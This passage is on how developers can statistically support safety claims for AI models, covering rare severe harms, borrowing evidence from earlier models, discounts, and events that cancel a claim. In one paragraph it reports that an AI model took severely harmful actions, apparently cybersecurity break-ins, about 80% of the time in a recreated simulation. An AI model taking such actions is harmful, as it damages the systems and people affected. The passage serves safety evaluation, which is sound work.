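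Severe harms that are too rare to test for are a harder problem. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) raised this problem for conventional software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that even the international safety standard IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing, acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. A developer might therefore argue that an earlier model's long record is the only evidence available.

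Such a record is worth reporting, but it cannot support a precise probability for the new model. Suppose the old model caused no severe harm in 3 million uses and the new one passes 10,000 tests. If the new model's true failure rate were one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit, it would still have a 37% chance of passing them all. A claim that the new model meets the limit would therefore depend almost entirely on the assumption that the two models are alike.

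A better approach is to test the circumstances in which a severe failure would be likely. When Anthropic recreated the situation behind its rare cybersecurity break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, so two runs of that simulation would have had a 96% chance of revealing the problem. But this works only if someone thinks of the right circumstances, and Anthropic built the simulation only after the incidents. For harms that nobody can provoke safely, the developer should state the assumption of similarity and rely more on safeguards that limit the damage if that assumption is wrong.

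### What the claim should report

A borrowed claim should give readers enough information to reject the borrowing and still use the rest. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a Bayesian framework for testing language models, allows evaluators to reuse earlier evidence "when justified". The table shows what that justification could look like for the developer with 200 clean tests:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
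| The claim | Under the stated settings, the new model fails fewer than 1% of the specified tasks |
| Sources and reasons | One predecessor with no failures in 1,000 tests; the training changes since then; the results of a paired re-test; the other predecessors considered and why the developer left them out |
| Discount | 0.1, recorded before testing the new model |
| Result with borrowing | 95.1% probability that the claim is true |
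| Result without borrowing | 86.7%, or 95% for a limit of 1.5% |
| Tipping point | A discount of 0.098 |
| Chance of passing at different true failure rates | 82% at 0.1%, 13% at 1%, 5% at 1.5%, 2% at 2% |
| Events that cancel the claim | A serious incident with the source model, a change to the new model or its settings, or 10 failures in 500 reviewed cases of real use |

It matters when the developer sets the discount, because this one is only just above the tipping point. If the new model had failed once, a developer who could set the discount after seeing the results could have raised it to 0.272 and still made the claim. If the true failure rate is 1%, allowing that one failure would increase the chance of a false claim from 13% to 40%. The developer can use a paired re-test to choose the discount, but only with different tests from the 200 behind the claim, because otherwise the same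 results would count twice.

The true failure rates in the table should cover the drift seen in earlier releases. If some releases were 5 percentage points worse than their predecessors, a table that stopped at 2% would leave out a plausible case, although a model that bad would rarely pass 200 tests. Smaller drifts matter more, because among models over the limit, those just over it are the most likely to pass.

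The events that would cancel a safety claim need to be specific enough for someone to notice them. Ten or more failures in 500 cases would occur only about 3% of the time if the true rate were 1%, so that result would be good evidence that the claim was wrong. Changes to the model are harder to notice for companies that build products on someone else's model. As Lee and colleagues point out, the supplier may update the model without telling its customers, so the version in use may no longer be the one they tested. These companies need the supplier either to keep the version fixed or to promise to notify them of changes.

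If the only problem is with the source model, the developer can return to the result calculated without borrowing and claim a limit of 1.5% instead of 1%. Another 98 clean tests of the new model would restore the original claim without data from the old one. If the new model has changed or failed in real use, the 200 tests may no longer apply to it either, and the developer has to test it again.
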